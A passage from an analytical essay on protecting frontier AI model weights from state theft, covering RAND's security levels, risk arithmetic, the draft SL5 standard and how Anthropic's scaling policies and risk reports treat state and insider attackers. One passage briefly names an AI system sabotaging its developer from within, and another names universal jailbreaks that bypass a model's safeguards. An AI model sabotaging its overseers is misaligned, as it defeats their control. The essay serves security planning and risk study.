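| 20% | 24% | 67% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 89% | 16% |

If the chance of facing a top-priority operation is 5 per cent, for example, the risk with SL4 is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5%. Top-priority operations account for almost a third of that risk, and for half of the risk once their chance reaches 11 per cent. A developer that is right to think it is "probably not a top priority" can therefore still face most of its risk from top-priority operations.

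In the table, moving from SL4 to SL5 lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points if the chance of a top-priority operation is 5 per cent, and by 29 points if it is 50 per cent. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the improvement is worth about $1 billion at the lower chance and $2.9 billion at the higher. At either chance, the developer should buy SL5 if it costs an extra $500 million, but not if it costs an extra $5 billion. Uncertainty about the developer's priority to attackers affects the decision only if the extra cost is between $1 billion and $2.9 billion.

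The value of the improvement depends on whose harm the developer counts. If the company would suffer only $1 billion of the $10 billion, the improvement is worth between $100 million and $290 million to its shareholders, and the rest of the benefit goes to other people. Ladish argued that companies' own incentives might be enough to get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

Better information would narrow the range. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories. If an intelligence service had seen part of a rival's target list and warned a laboratory, the warning would be strong evidence that the laboratory ranks high. A laboratory that received no warning would have only weak evidence of a low rank, because the service may not have seen the list or may be protecting its source.

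### When routine attempts add up

A developer may face several routine operations. If five of them each have a 10 per cent chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With 16 attempts it rises to about 81 per cent, slightly more than the hypothetical 80 per cent for one top-priority operation. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out routine operations more than 100 times a year, so 16 attempts on a well-known laboratory over several years are plausible.

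Suppose a developer with SL4 protection is certain to face five routine attempts, which put its total risk at 41 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a top-priority operation raises that risk only to 43 per cent, while adding a 50 per cent chance raises it to 65 per cent. When the chance is low, the developer can see that its protection is inadequate without settling whether it is a top priority.

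The developer might not need SL5, though. To bring the combined risk from five attempts down to 10 per cent, it would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Stronger versions of SL4 measures might achieve this, especially if the developer learned from every attempt it detected.

Repeated attempts add less risk if they are likely to fail for the same reason, but a failed attempt can give the next team a stolen password or a map of the network. Gekker and colleagues write that state attackers coordinate across campaigns and share tools, while defenders often work alone.

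Repeated attempts can reflect high priority. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker may make more attempts when the prize is worth more. Five routine (OC4) operations at the $10 million limit would cost a state $50 million, but RAND's scale would still count them all as routine because it classifies each operation separately. A state could therefore spend more on routine operations against a target than many top-priority operations cost.

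If the attempts come from five different states, the developer may not be a high priority for any of them. It should then base its protection on the total effort it expects from all capable attackers, rather than on how highly the most interested attacker ranks it. This is a weakness in an argument that considers only top-priority operations, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion that stopping most routine operations may not be enough.

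### From expected attacks to required protection

How much protection a developer should have depends on how much risk of theft is acceptable, which someone has to decide based on how much harm the theft would do. Even a perfect forecast of the attacks would not replace that decision. RAND cautions that its security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required".

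How much a state wants a model can differ greatly from how much harm its theft would do. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. A state with its own weapons scientists might have little use for the model, so it would be a low priority for theft, but the public would have good reason to demand strong protection against criminals and terrorists. Safety training would help little after a theft. Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars removing it from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were available to download. Conversely, a state might badly want a model that would save its industries billions, while the theft might mainly hurt the developer's shareholders.

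The protection a developer needs depends on both the attacker's priority and the harm a successful operation could cause. Priority helps the developer estimate which operations it will face, while the potential harm determines how often it can tolerate one succeeding. For the most powerful general-purpose models, priority and potential harm are probably both high, because abilities that make a model valuable to a state can also make it dangerous if misused.

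The argument also assumes that extra protection works, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about this. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, which would mean that a developer's rank makes no difference above that level. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority (OC5) operation. If the second group is right, a top-priority target should put less effort into guarding the weights and more into limiting what a thief could do with them, or not train the model at all. The case for SL5 depends on both groups being wrong.

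### Different levels for different assets

A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for the weights and level 2 for algorithmic insights. But the weights may not always rank higher. Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately. Applying stolen insights requires chips, data and engineers, but the insights can improve every later model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with a strong AI industry might therefore prefer the insights, while one without the means to train a model would prefer the weights.

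Lower priority doesn't always justify lower protection either. Suppose a state values the insights a quarter as much as the weights. If a unit of effort cost the state the same for both, then under the effort model, the insights would need a defence a quarter as strong. But if each unit of effort spent on stealing the insights also costs a quarter as much, the two differences cancel out, and the developer needs an equally strong defence for both.

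A developer could reasonably accept more risk for its insights than for its weights because equal protection would slow down the research that produces both. It can restrict its weights to a few servers, but its researchers have to share ideas to do their jobs. At level 4, the measures for protecting insights include strict rules on international travel, limits on remote work and reviews of what employees publish.

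The levels aren't completely independent. A thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to create them, so strictly protecting the insights achieves less if the weights are easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat suitable protection for the weights as a requirement for protecting the insights.

The protection a developer needs also depends on how long its secrets stay valuable. Some insights give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them, and a model loses much of its value to a thief once better ones are freely available. A facility that takes five years to build would open too late to protect a technique that rivals will discover within a year, though it could protect whatever the developer is working on by then.

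## Can a top-priority target be protected?

SL5 is the level of protection that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations. It includes every measure RAND lists for SL4 and adds 17 more. The table shows the additions that most clearly address an attacker willing to commit more resources. RAND doesn't match each measure to a resource the attacker might use, so the last column is an inference from RAND's definition of OC5.

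| Area | SL4 | Added at SL5 | What a top-priority operation brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated storage for the weights, with few connections | A completely separate network, except for weights in production use | Enough zero-days and skill to get through almost any connection |
| Layers of security | Four independent layers | Eight | A better chance of breaking each layer |
| Suppliers | Approved software only, with records of how its maker built it | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Time to corrupt a supplier's product |
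| Physical access | Logs of everyone who enters; no devices near the machines | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections | Years to recruit an employee or get an agent hired |
| Key staff | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Active protection of executives and people who handle sensitive material | Resources for blackmail and threats |
| Leaked signals | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest signal-reading attacks | Added noise, time delays, and model responses that always take equally long | Specialists and equipment for advanced attacks |

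Complete isolation stops the state from attacking over the internet from home, which is its easiest method, but doesn't by itself stop a top-priority operation. RAND's experts gave such an operation a 60–80 per cent chance of gaining digital access to an isolated network, although they assumed an otherwise ordinary company. Isolation mainly forces the state to use an agent, a corrupted component or a break-in, as the Stuxnet attackers apparently had to, so it must be combined with the stricter rules for staff and suppliers. A few terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket, and RAND wanted policies that would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

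The number of independent layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a routine operation has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, its chance of getting through four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A top-priority operation with a 71 per cent chance per layer would get through four layers 25 per cent of the time, and eight layers would bring the risk back down to about 6 per cent. An operation with a 90 per cent chance per layer would get through all eight 43 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the layers are independent. If one administrator holds the passwords for five of the eight, those five effectively count as one, which leaves four layers.

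If nobody is ever alone with the machines, a state has to recruit two people who work the same shift, or one who can deceive a nearby colleague. A routine operation might not manage that in a year, but a top-priority one has more time. It can also threaten employees it can't bribe, which is presumably why SL5 extends protection to staff.

The supplier rules respond to attacks like the one on SolarWinds, whose customers installed a backdoor as part of a genuine update. Most AI developers can't make their own chips, so they would have to decide whose chips to trust.

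Computers also give off faint signals that a nearby attacker can sometimes read. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against this for unclassified sites, so a developer that follows ordinary good practice would probably not have enough.

Some SL5 measures could hurt the developer. The developer keeps no backup method for recovering lost encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. A mistake could therefore lock the developer out of its own model. Engineers also can't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

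### What was missing in 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND left out measures that needed new science or might never work. Several of the measures it included still needed development, and no commercial product could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

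The hardest case was a model in commercial use. A developer can disconnect a model it is training or studying, but a chatbot has to answer customers over the internet, and the machines that run it need the weights. RAND therefore exempted weights in production from complete isolation and called for research on special hardware to hold them, similar to the hardware security modules that banks use to perform calculations with a secret key without releasing it.

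Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two- to three-year programme, led by the White House, on hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. Companies can't buy some of this help. For example, the American government has anti-tampering technology that it has been reluctant to share. Under the proposal, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would also attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, because commercial testers can't reproduce a leading state's methods. An agency may have to give up a zero-day after exposing it in an exercise. Deeper background checks might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules on nuclear plants as a precedent.

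Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against highly prioritised state operations. The proposed programme to build such facilities would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. These could also take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it needed stronger protection. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them in partnership with companies.

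According to Nevo, companies won't pay for this alone because they bear only part of the harm from an attack, and a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that don't. The programme would therefore fund tools for SL5 that companies or agencies could deploy quickly if they needed them. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly want Washington to treat these companies' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

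### A standard that starts with buildings, chips and staff

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to create the same option with the industry's help. It aims to make AI companies able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so, according to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The group published a first draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls, or security requirements, in 10 families. They don't cover everything a developer needs for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues left most of the familiar measures for later versions and began with the ones that developers have to plan years ahead:

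- **Buildings.** The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area have to form one continuous enclosure, with no windows unless safety codes require them and with shielding against escaping radio signals. Builders can include this in a new data centre far more easily than they can add it to a finished one.
- **Chips.** An AI chip has to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it or physically attacks the chip. Such features take years to develop, and a customer can influence them only while the maker is still designing the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of their security, and the commercial threat models for such chips exclude physical attacks.
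- **Staff.** A developer sorts employees into five levels of access, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at the higher ones. Only people at the top level may enter a protected area unescorted, and at least two have to be present at all times.

The number of controls is a poor guide to how long a security level takes to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls, six times as many as the SL5 draft, but its designers expect that a developer can implement them in 6 to 12 months.

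Even if the protection is ready by 2028, it may be too late. The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force thinks developers will probably reach that stage before they reach SL5 unless something changes. A state's interest in the weights could then rise sharply before the protection is ready.

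In the draft design, the weights stay in enclaves inside a larger isolated network. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and researchers can't write or try out programs there. A physical limit on the speed of the connection out of each enclave would prevent anyone from copying the weights out quickly, even if every other measure failed. The limit works because the files are so large. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours at a billion bits per second, but about six months at a million.

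The limit would also slow down the developer. A company that trains a model across several data centres has to move large amounts of data between them, and anything over the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this kind of training may be infeasible.

The isolation is not complete. The network has no outside connections, but it can link buildings in different cities, including remote offices, through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can secure such long links against a state. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, or whether anyone can reliably detect material that an attacker has planted in outside data to corrupt a model. Isolation can't remove this last risk for a laboratory that needs new training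 data.

The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number at 0.1. Contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer and several Anthropic employees, though the task force notes in the acknowledgements that contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents. The task force doesn't name a developer that has adopted the standard in either the draft or its public description of the project.

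RAND has become more optimistic about protecting one use of AI, running trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) concludes that SL5 data centres for this purpose can be built today with proven technologies. The designs divide the system into separate parts and use devices that let data through in only one direction. Because the buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, the report recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the claim still needs a practical test.

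These data centres would suit a small number of trusted users, while the task force's draft covers training and internal use. Neither yet offers a practical way to serve a popular chatbot at SL5. A developer that sells public access to its best model would therefore still have a copy of the weights under weaker protection.

### Would SL5 stop a top-priority operation?

The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about whether measures beyond SL3 were needed or would work. They argued most about measures that would interfere with people's work. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave a system. Supporters thought these limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate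 work, but critics thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The task force's draft reflects the supporters' view, since it includes a physical limit on each enclave.

A similar argument took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post reacting to o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. One commenter thought developers would need SL5 by the time AI made AI research ten times faster. They took SL5 to mean an 80–90 per cent chance that one of China's top three cyber operations of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years. Another commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could provide that.

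The 80–90 per cent standard is stricter than RAND's. Stopping "most" operations could mean stopping 51 per cent, and RAND doesn't specify how long the protection has to last. But even the stricter standard allows a lot of risk. If the risk stayed constant over time, an 80 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years would mean a 43 per cent chance of theft within five years, and a 90 per cent chance would mean 23 per cent. Two years of protection might still be enough for a model that better ones will soon replace.

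Part of jbash's argument was that the measures wouldn't work. At first, jbash thought the other commenter meant the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state. Even after seeing the definition of OC5, jbash thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use for two years. jbash said RAND had left out many standard spying techniques, though the comment doesn't list them.

Some independent evidence supports this pessimism. SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the American government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret material. RAND's examples of severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies, which presumably had that protection. However, successful protection rarely makes the news, and a laboratory could give far fewer people access to its weights than an intelligence agency gives to its secrets.

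The other part of jbash's argument was that nobody would adopt the measures. In jbash's experience, organisations that were told what their desired level of security required often refused, installed a deeply inadequate substitute and treated it as equivalent. jbash saw an early sign of this in RAND's call for "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", since a completely isolated network shouldn't have external connections. The same objection applies to the draft standard's links between cities. Security staff at leading AI companies helped with that draft, which suggests more interest than jbash expected, but this is weak evidence that their companies will adopt the standard, because helping with a draft costs much less than constructing a building.

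When asked for an alternative, jbash leaned towards limiting the damage after a theft, because security strict enough to prevent one would practically shut a company down and let a less careful competitor take the lead. But jbash expected little from that approach either, since companies would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

Nobody has evidence from a working SL5 site that could show whether the measures are strong enough. Nevo has proposed attacks by the NSA and the CIA, which would come closest to a test, but teams working on a quarterly schedule couldn't reproduce an operation that takes years.

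### Could a state commit more than OC5 allows?

RAND's scale stops at 1,000 people and $1 billion, well below what a large state could spend on one target. The commenter who wanted SL5 warned that developers might soon afterwards have to resist an attack of "unprecedentedly high effort". jbash's first reading of the comment suggests this could happen if a government ranked AI alongside the survival of the state and above taking Taiwan.

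A government might make an AI developer its top-priority target if a rival seemed close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives either to acquire a model that could do this or to stop a rival from having it. A state that only wants to stop a rival would have more ways to attack, because it could destroy the data centre instead of copying the model.

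Extra money would help the attackers only up to a point. If the FBI's figure for China is right, China could assign 10,000 hackers to one laboratory, ten times OC5's headcount, and use less than 6 per cent of its hackers. But it would still have to take scarce specialists and agents from other operations.

A larger change might be in what the state would risk. A government that feared for its survival might accept sanctions, use up its stock of zero-days in a few weeks, or send soldiers. RAND's experts gave a military takeover only a 20–40 per cent chance of success in OC5, but a state ready for war could presumably do better. A company can't be responsible for stopping an army, so its protection would then depend on its own government's armed forces and threats of retaliation.

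### What partial protection is worth

A developer that can't reach SL5, or doubts that it works, can still delay a theft and improve its chances of noticing one. With the limit of a million bits per second, a thief needs six months to copy the 2-terabyte model. If the developer has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the transfer in any given week (an invented figure), it has a 41 per cent chance of noticing the theft before the copy is complete. Without the limit, the thief could finish in an afternoon. A thief who compressed the weights first would need less time, so the developer would have to allow for compression when setting the limit.

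Stronger defences also make a state risk more if its attack is exposed. A guessed password may be enough to steal a model from a poorly protected company, but if the company uses isolated storage, the state may have to use an agent, who could go to prison, or a tampered component, which investigators could later examine. A state that wants the model badly enough will accept the risk. But it can't use the same agent against another laboratory at the same time, and if the attempt is discovered, other developers can look for the same methods.

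Many of the measures also work against much weaker attackers. RAND's SL3 controls, published in August 2026, address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer that neglected these controls while spending five years preparing for a top-priority operation could lose its weights to a criminal gang in the first year.

The value of delaying a theft depends on the harm it would cause. If the main harm is losing a technological lead, a year's delay may prevent most of it, because the stolen model will be out of date. If the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the delay helps only if others use the time to prepare. Partial protection can increase the danger if it makes a developer confident enough to train a model it would have postponed if it had expected the weights to be stolen.

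## How do developers' and regulators' commitments treat priority?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote part of this distinction into its public safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy's ASL-3 security standard covered state-sponsored programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques and excluded those that "specifically target us". The same intelligence service could therefore be covered or excluded, depending on how it attacked.

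Under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the baseline, Anthropic's security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. ASL-3 required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the model's weights.

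The attackers in scope also included political hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days. The list specified which attacks the defence had to stop, which made it more informative than "we face nation-states".

### Targeted attacks and new attacks

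Anthropic defined the state programmes it covered mainly by their techniques, and the ones it excluded by their choice of target. This leaves two kinds of state attack in doubt:

| | Familiar techniques | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at many organisations** | Covered | Unclear |
| **Aimed at Anthropic** | Unclear | Excluded |

Russia's SVR targeted Microsoft and broke in by guessing passwords. Read literally, ASL-3 would exclude the same attack on Anthropic, because a state would be specifically targeting the company. But Anthropic's examples of targeting were new attack methods and compromised insiders, and it would be odd to cover password guessing by a criminal gang but not by a spy agency. It is also unclear whether ASL-3 would exclude an attack like the SolarWinds operation, which used a new method but began broadly, with a backdoor that went to about 18,000 customers.

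These gaps have little effect on the defences, since a second login step blocks a guessed password whoever guessed it. They would matter if someone asked after a theft whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

ASL-3 doesn't distinguish routine operations from top-priority ones. Either kind would fall outside the standard if it targeted Anthropic and used new methods. This makes the standard closer to NIST's targeting scale than to RAND's categories. A laboratory could be low on a state's list of targets and still face a targeted attack that a standard like ASL-3 doesn't cover.

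### Why Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks

Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reason concerns what a thief would gain, not whether a state will attack or how many resources it would commit.

The rule is reasonable when applied to harm, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can guide a beginner. Anthropic expected that meeting ASL-3 would require about 5–10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

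Under the policy, Anthropic also expected to need a higher standard, ASL-4, once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic would also need at least ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries", once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. It promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

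One weakness in Anthropic's reasoning is that it covers only the first thief, while the harm from a theft depends on everyone who eventually gets the model. A state would have good reasons to guard stolen weights, since sharing them would give away its advantage and perhaps reveal the theft, but it might not keep them to itself. The hacking kit Coruna, for example, eventually reached a criminal group. If stolen weights spread in the same way, the beginners whose misuse ASL-3 was supposed to prevent could get the model without its safeguards.

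A state might also want the model for something other than weapons or AI research. Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks among the abilities that needed further assessment, but set no threshold for them that would trigger stronger security. A model could therefore become useful to a state's hackers and still be below every threshold for ASL-4.

### The May 2025 change on insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic (2026) calls it a minor revision that amended a footnote. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

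The change was larger than it sounds because Anthropic defined "sophisticated" to cover anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition classifies insiders by access, regardless of skill, so even an average engineer with the right permissions counts as sophisticated rather than basic.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is weaker in one respect than RAND's SL3, which should likely stop both a cybercrime syndicate and a disgruntled senior researcher. ASL-3 covers the syndicate but not the researcher, and it is unclear whether it covers a syndicate that bribes the researcher.

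The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. For weapons, Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, Anthropic saw the main danger as an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

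The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible. A jailbreak can spread quickly online, and trying one is much easier than stealing several terabytes of data. However, a developer can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights. A single employee who published them would also give a very large number of people a model without safeguards.

The argument about the small number of employees depends on how much a state wants the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 employees can access the weights and that each decides independently whether to steal them. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year without outside encouragement, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent. If a state wants the model enough to approach all 200, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of agreeing, the chance that it recruits at least one is about 33 per cent.

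In RAND's scores, recruiting people is also one of the methods that gain most from extra resources. By excluding insiders with access, Anthropic removed from the standard one of the main ways a state that gives a theft high priority could succeed.

Despite the exclusion, Anthropic has some protection against these employees. When it first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in the same month, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and said it would keep improving protection against more sophisticated insiders. A state that had recruited one employee would then have to recruit or deceive a second. If recruitments were independent and any two recruits could work together, the chance of recruiting at least two of the 200 would be about 6 per cent.

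Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. It used more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to hold back models that it couldn't adequately secure. If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could implement neither that standard nor a temporary substitute, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until security was ready.

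Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this approach. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for more capable models in place alone, and quoted as an example RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

RAND's judgement supports only part of that argument. Anthropic could fairly cite it as evidence that SL5, the hardest level, was out of reach, but it is weak evidence about whether the company could have reached ASL-4, the next standard in its old policy. SL5 is for top-priority operations, while the policy described ASL-4 only as protection against state-level theft. That could have meant SL4, the level for routine state operations, and RAND did not make the same judgement about SL4. The judgement also dated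 from 2024.

Anthropic also argued that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because competitors with weaker protection would then set the pace of development. It could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Admitting that a level is out of reach is more useful to outsiders than applying the ASL-4 or ASL-5 label to a weak standard. Even so, the change removed a promise that would have forced the company to choose between adequate security and a more powerful model.

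#### Top-tier states and SL4

In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if it can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development.

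At the research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that stealing the weights won't make even users backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 seems too low for that goal, because a top-tier state can mount top-priority operations, and a model that automates AI research is about as attractive a target as a developer could create. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard aims for SL5 at about the same point.

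The mismatch arises because Anthropic names an actor and then chooses a level that RAND defined by type of operation. SL4 fits if Anthropic expects top-tier states to treat the model as a routine target, but not if it expects them to make the model a top priority. The policy doesn't include a forecast of which they will do, although Anthropic qualifies the level with "likely" and adds that developers should calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers.

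Those attackers exclude anyone bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic writes that members of such a regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This would lower the required security by changing what states want rather than what they can do. It would work only if the regime could detect theft or if its members no longer had much to gain from stealing weights, because two governments could follow the same safety rules and still want each other's models.

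Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself. At the research threshold, its own plan includes "moonshot" research into unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and detailed records of its AI development that it can search for threats. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had broadly achieved the moonshot's first goal, a prototype of how its key workflows and infrastructure would look under extreme security practices. A prototype can show which measures would disrupt research most, but it doesn't protect the weights now in use.

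The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before continuing. If there are such competitors and all of them have strong safety measures, it must match those measures. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's position among developers. A large lead would probably also make it a higher priority for foreign states, so the first condition would apply when the danger of theft was especially high. But if a competitor was close behind, the duty to delay could disappear while foreign states remained interested.

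### What the 2026 Risk Reports say about state theft

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, ASL-3 still did not cover targeted state programmes or sophisticated insiders, but the company gave a different reason. It wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

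Anthropic argued in 2025 that it didn't need to stop these attackers, but in a February 2026 report it wrote that it couldn't yet do so. The two reasons are compatible, and Anthropic found in the same report that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons. But it rated that risk as low "with substantial uncertainty", so the original reason had become harder to rely on. The new reason is also more useful for estimating the danger of theft, because it describes the defence itself.

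Anthropic published a second report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of it, describes the scope as largely unchanged. ASL-3 still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can chain new zero-days. Anthropic now adds that no leading AI developer can protect its weights from such attackers.

If this is right, probably no leading developer has reached SL4 either, because routine state operations can also use zero-days. The claim needs some caution because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences in detail, and a company that has not met a standard benefits if readers believe nobody else has.

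The table compares how Anthropic has dealt with state attackers in each document:

| Document | State attackers it addresses | What Anthropic promises or reports | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Those using broad, untargeted techniques; excludes those that specifically target Anthropic | Required protection; the model would not help the excluded states do much more harm | None, though it cites RAND's 2024 report as guidance |
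| Version 2.2, ASL-4 (May 2025) | "State-level adversaries" | Protection required at later thresholds, with details to follow | None |
| First Risk Report (February 2026) | Excludes targeted programmes and new zero-day chains | Defence would take more investment than Anthropic has achieved | None for ASL-3 |
| Version 3.4, company plan for automated research (July 2026) | The world's best-resourced attackers | Research projects and detailed internal records | None |
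| Version 3.4, industry recommendation for automated research (July 2026) | Top-tier states | A strong argument that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely | Roughly SL4 |
| Second Risk Report (August 2026) | Excludes new zero-day chains | No leading developer can stop such attackers | None in the blog's account |

None of them separates routine state operations from top-priority ones, except indirectly where Anthropic borrows SL4 from RAND.

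#### A growing incentive to steal

According to the blog, the August report gives three reasons protecting weights will get harder. Developers are spreading their models across more computing providers, some with weaker security than others. AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. The incentive to steal weights is also rising, because other ways of getting a model's abilities are becoming more difficult.

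The last of these is the closest Anthropic comes to discussing priority. One alternative to theft is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk areas such as coding, hacking and biology. The company now rewrites some of the text its models produce while working, which makes the answers less useful for training. It also plans to keep more customer data to detect misuse spread over many requests.

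Each of these measures makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. In the effort model, a defence against distillation worsens the state's next best option, which can raise the value of the weights even if the AI model itself hasn't improved. Anthropic would then need stronger security around them. The measures can still be justified, because distillation can be cheap and stealing weights is difficult, but a developer should plan the two kinds of protection together.

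The incentive may be strongest for models that Anthropic doesn't sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company uses an internal model that appears more powerful than its best released one and has no plans to release it. Outsiders can't buy access to such a model or collect its answers as customers. A state that wanted its abilities would have to build an equivalent, steal the weights or find some way into Anthropic's internal systems.

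Attackers can sometimes gain access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, according to the blog, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. If contractors could do this, a state might manage something similar with a cheap operation. This access would be less useful than a copy of the weights, since Anthropic could cut it off at any time, but it might be enough for a short project.

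### Can outsiders check whether Anthropic meets ASL-3?

The standard is difficult to check because its main test is whether Anthropic is "highly protected" against "most" attempts, and neither term has a numerical threshold. A critic could count one successful theft by a criminal gang as proof of failure, while Anthropic could reply that it had stopped every other attempt.

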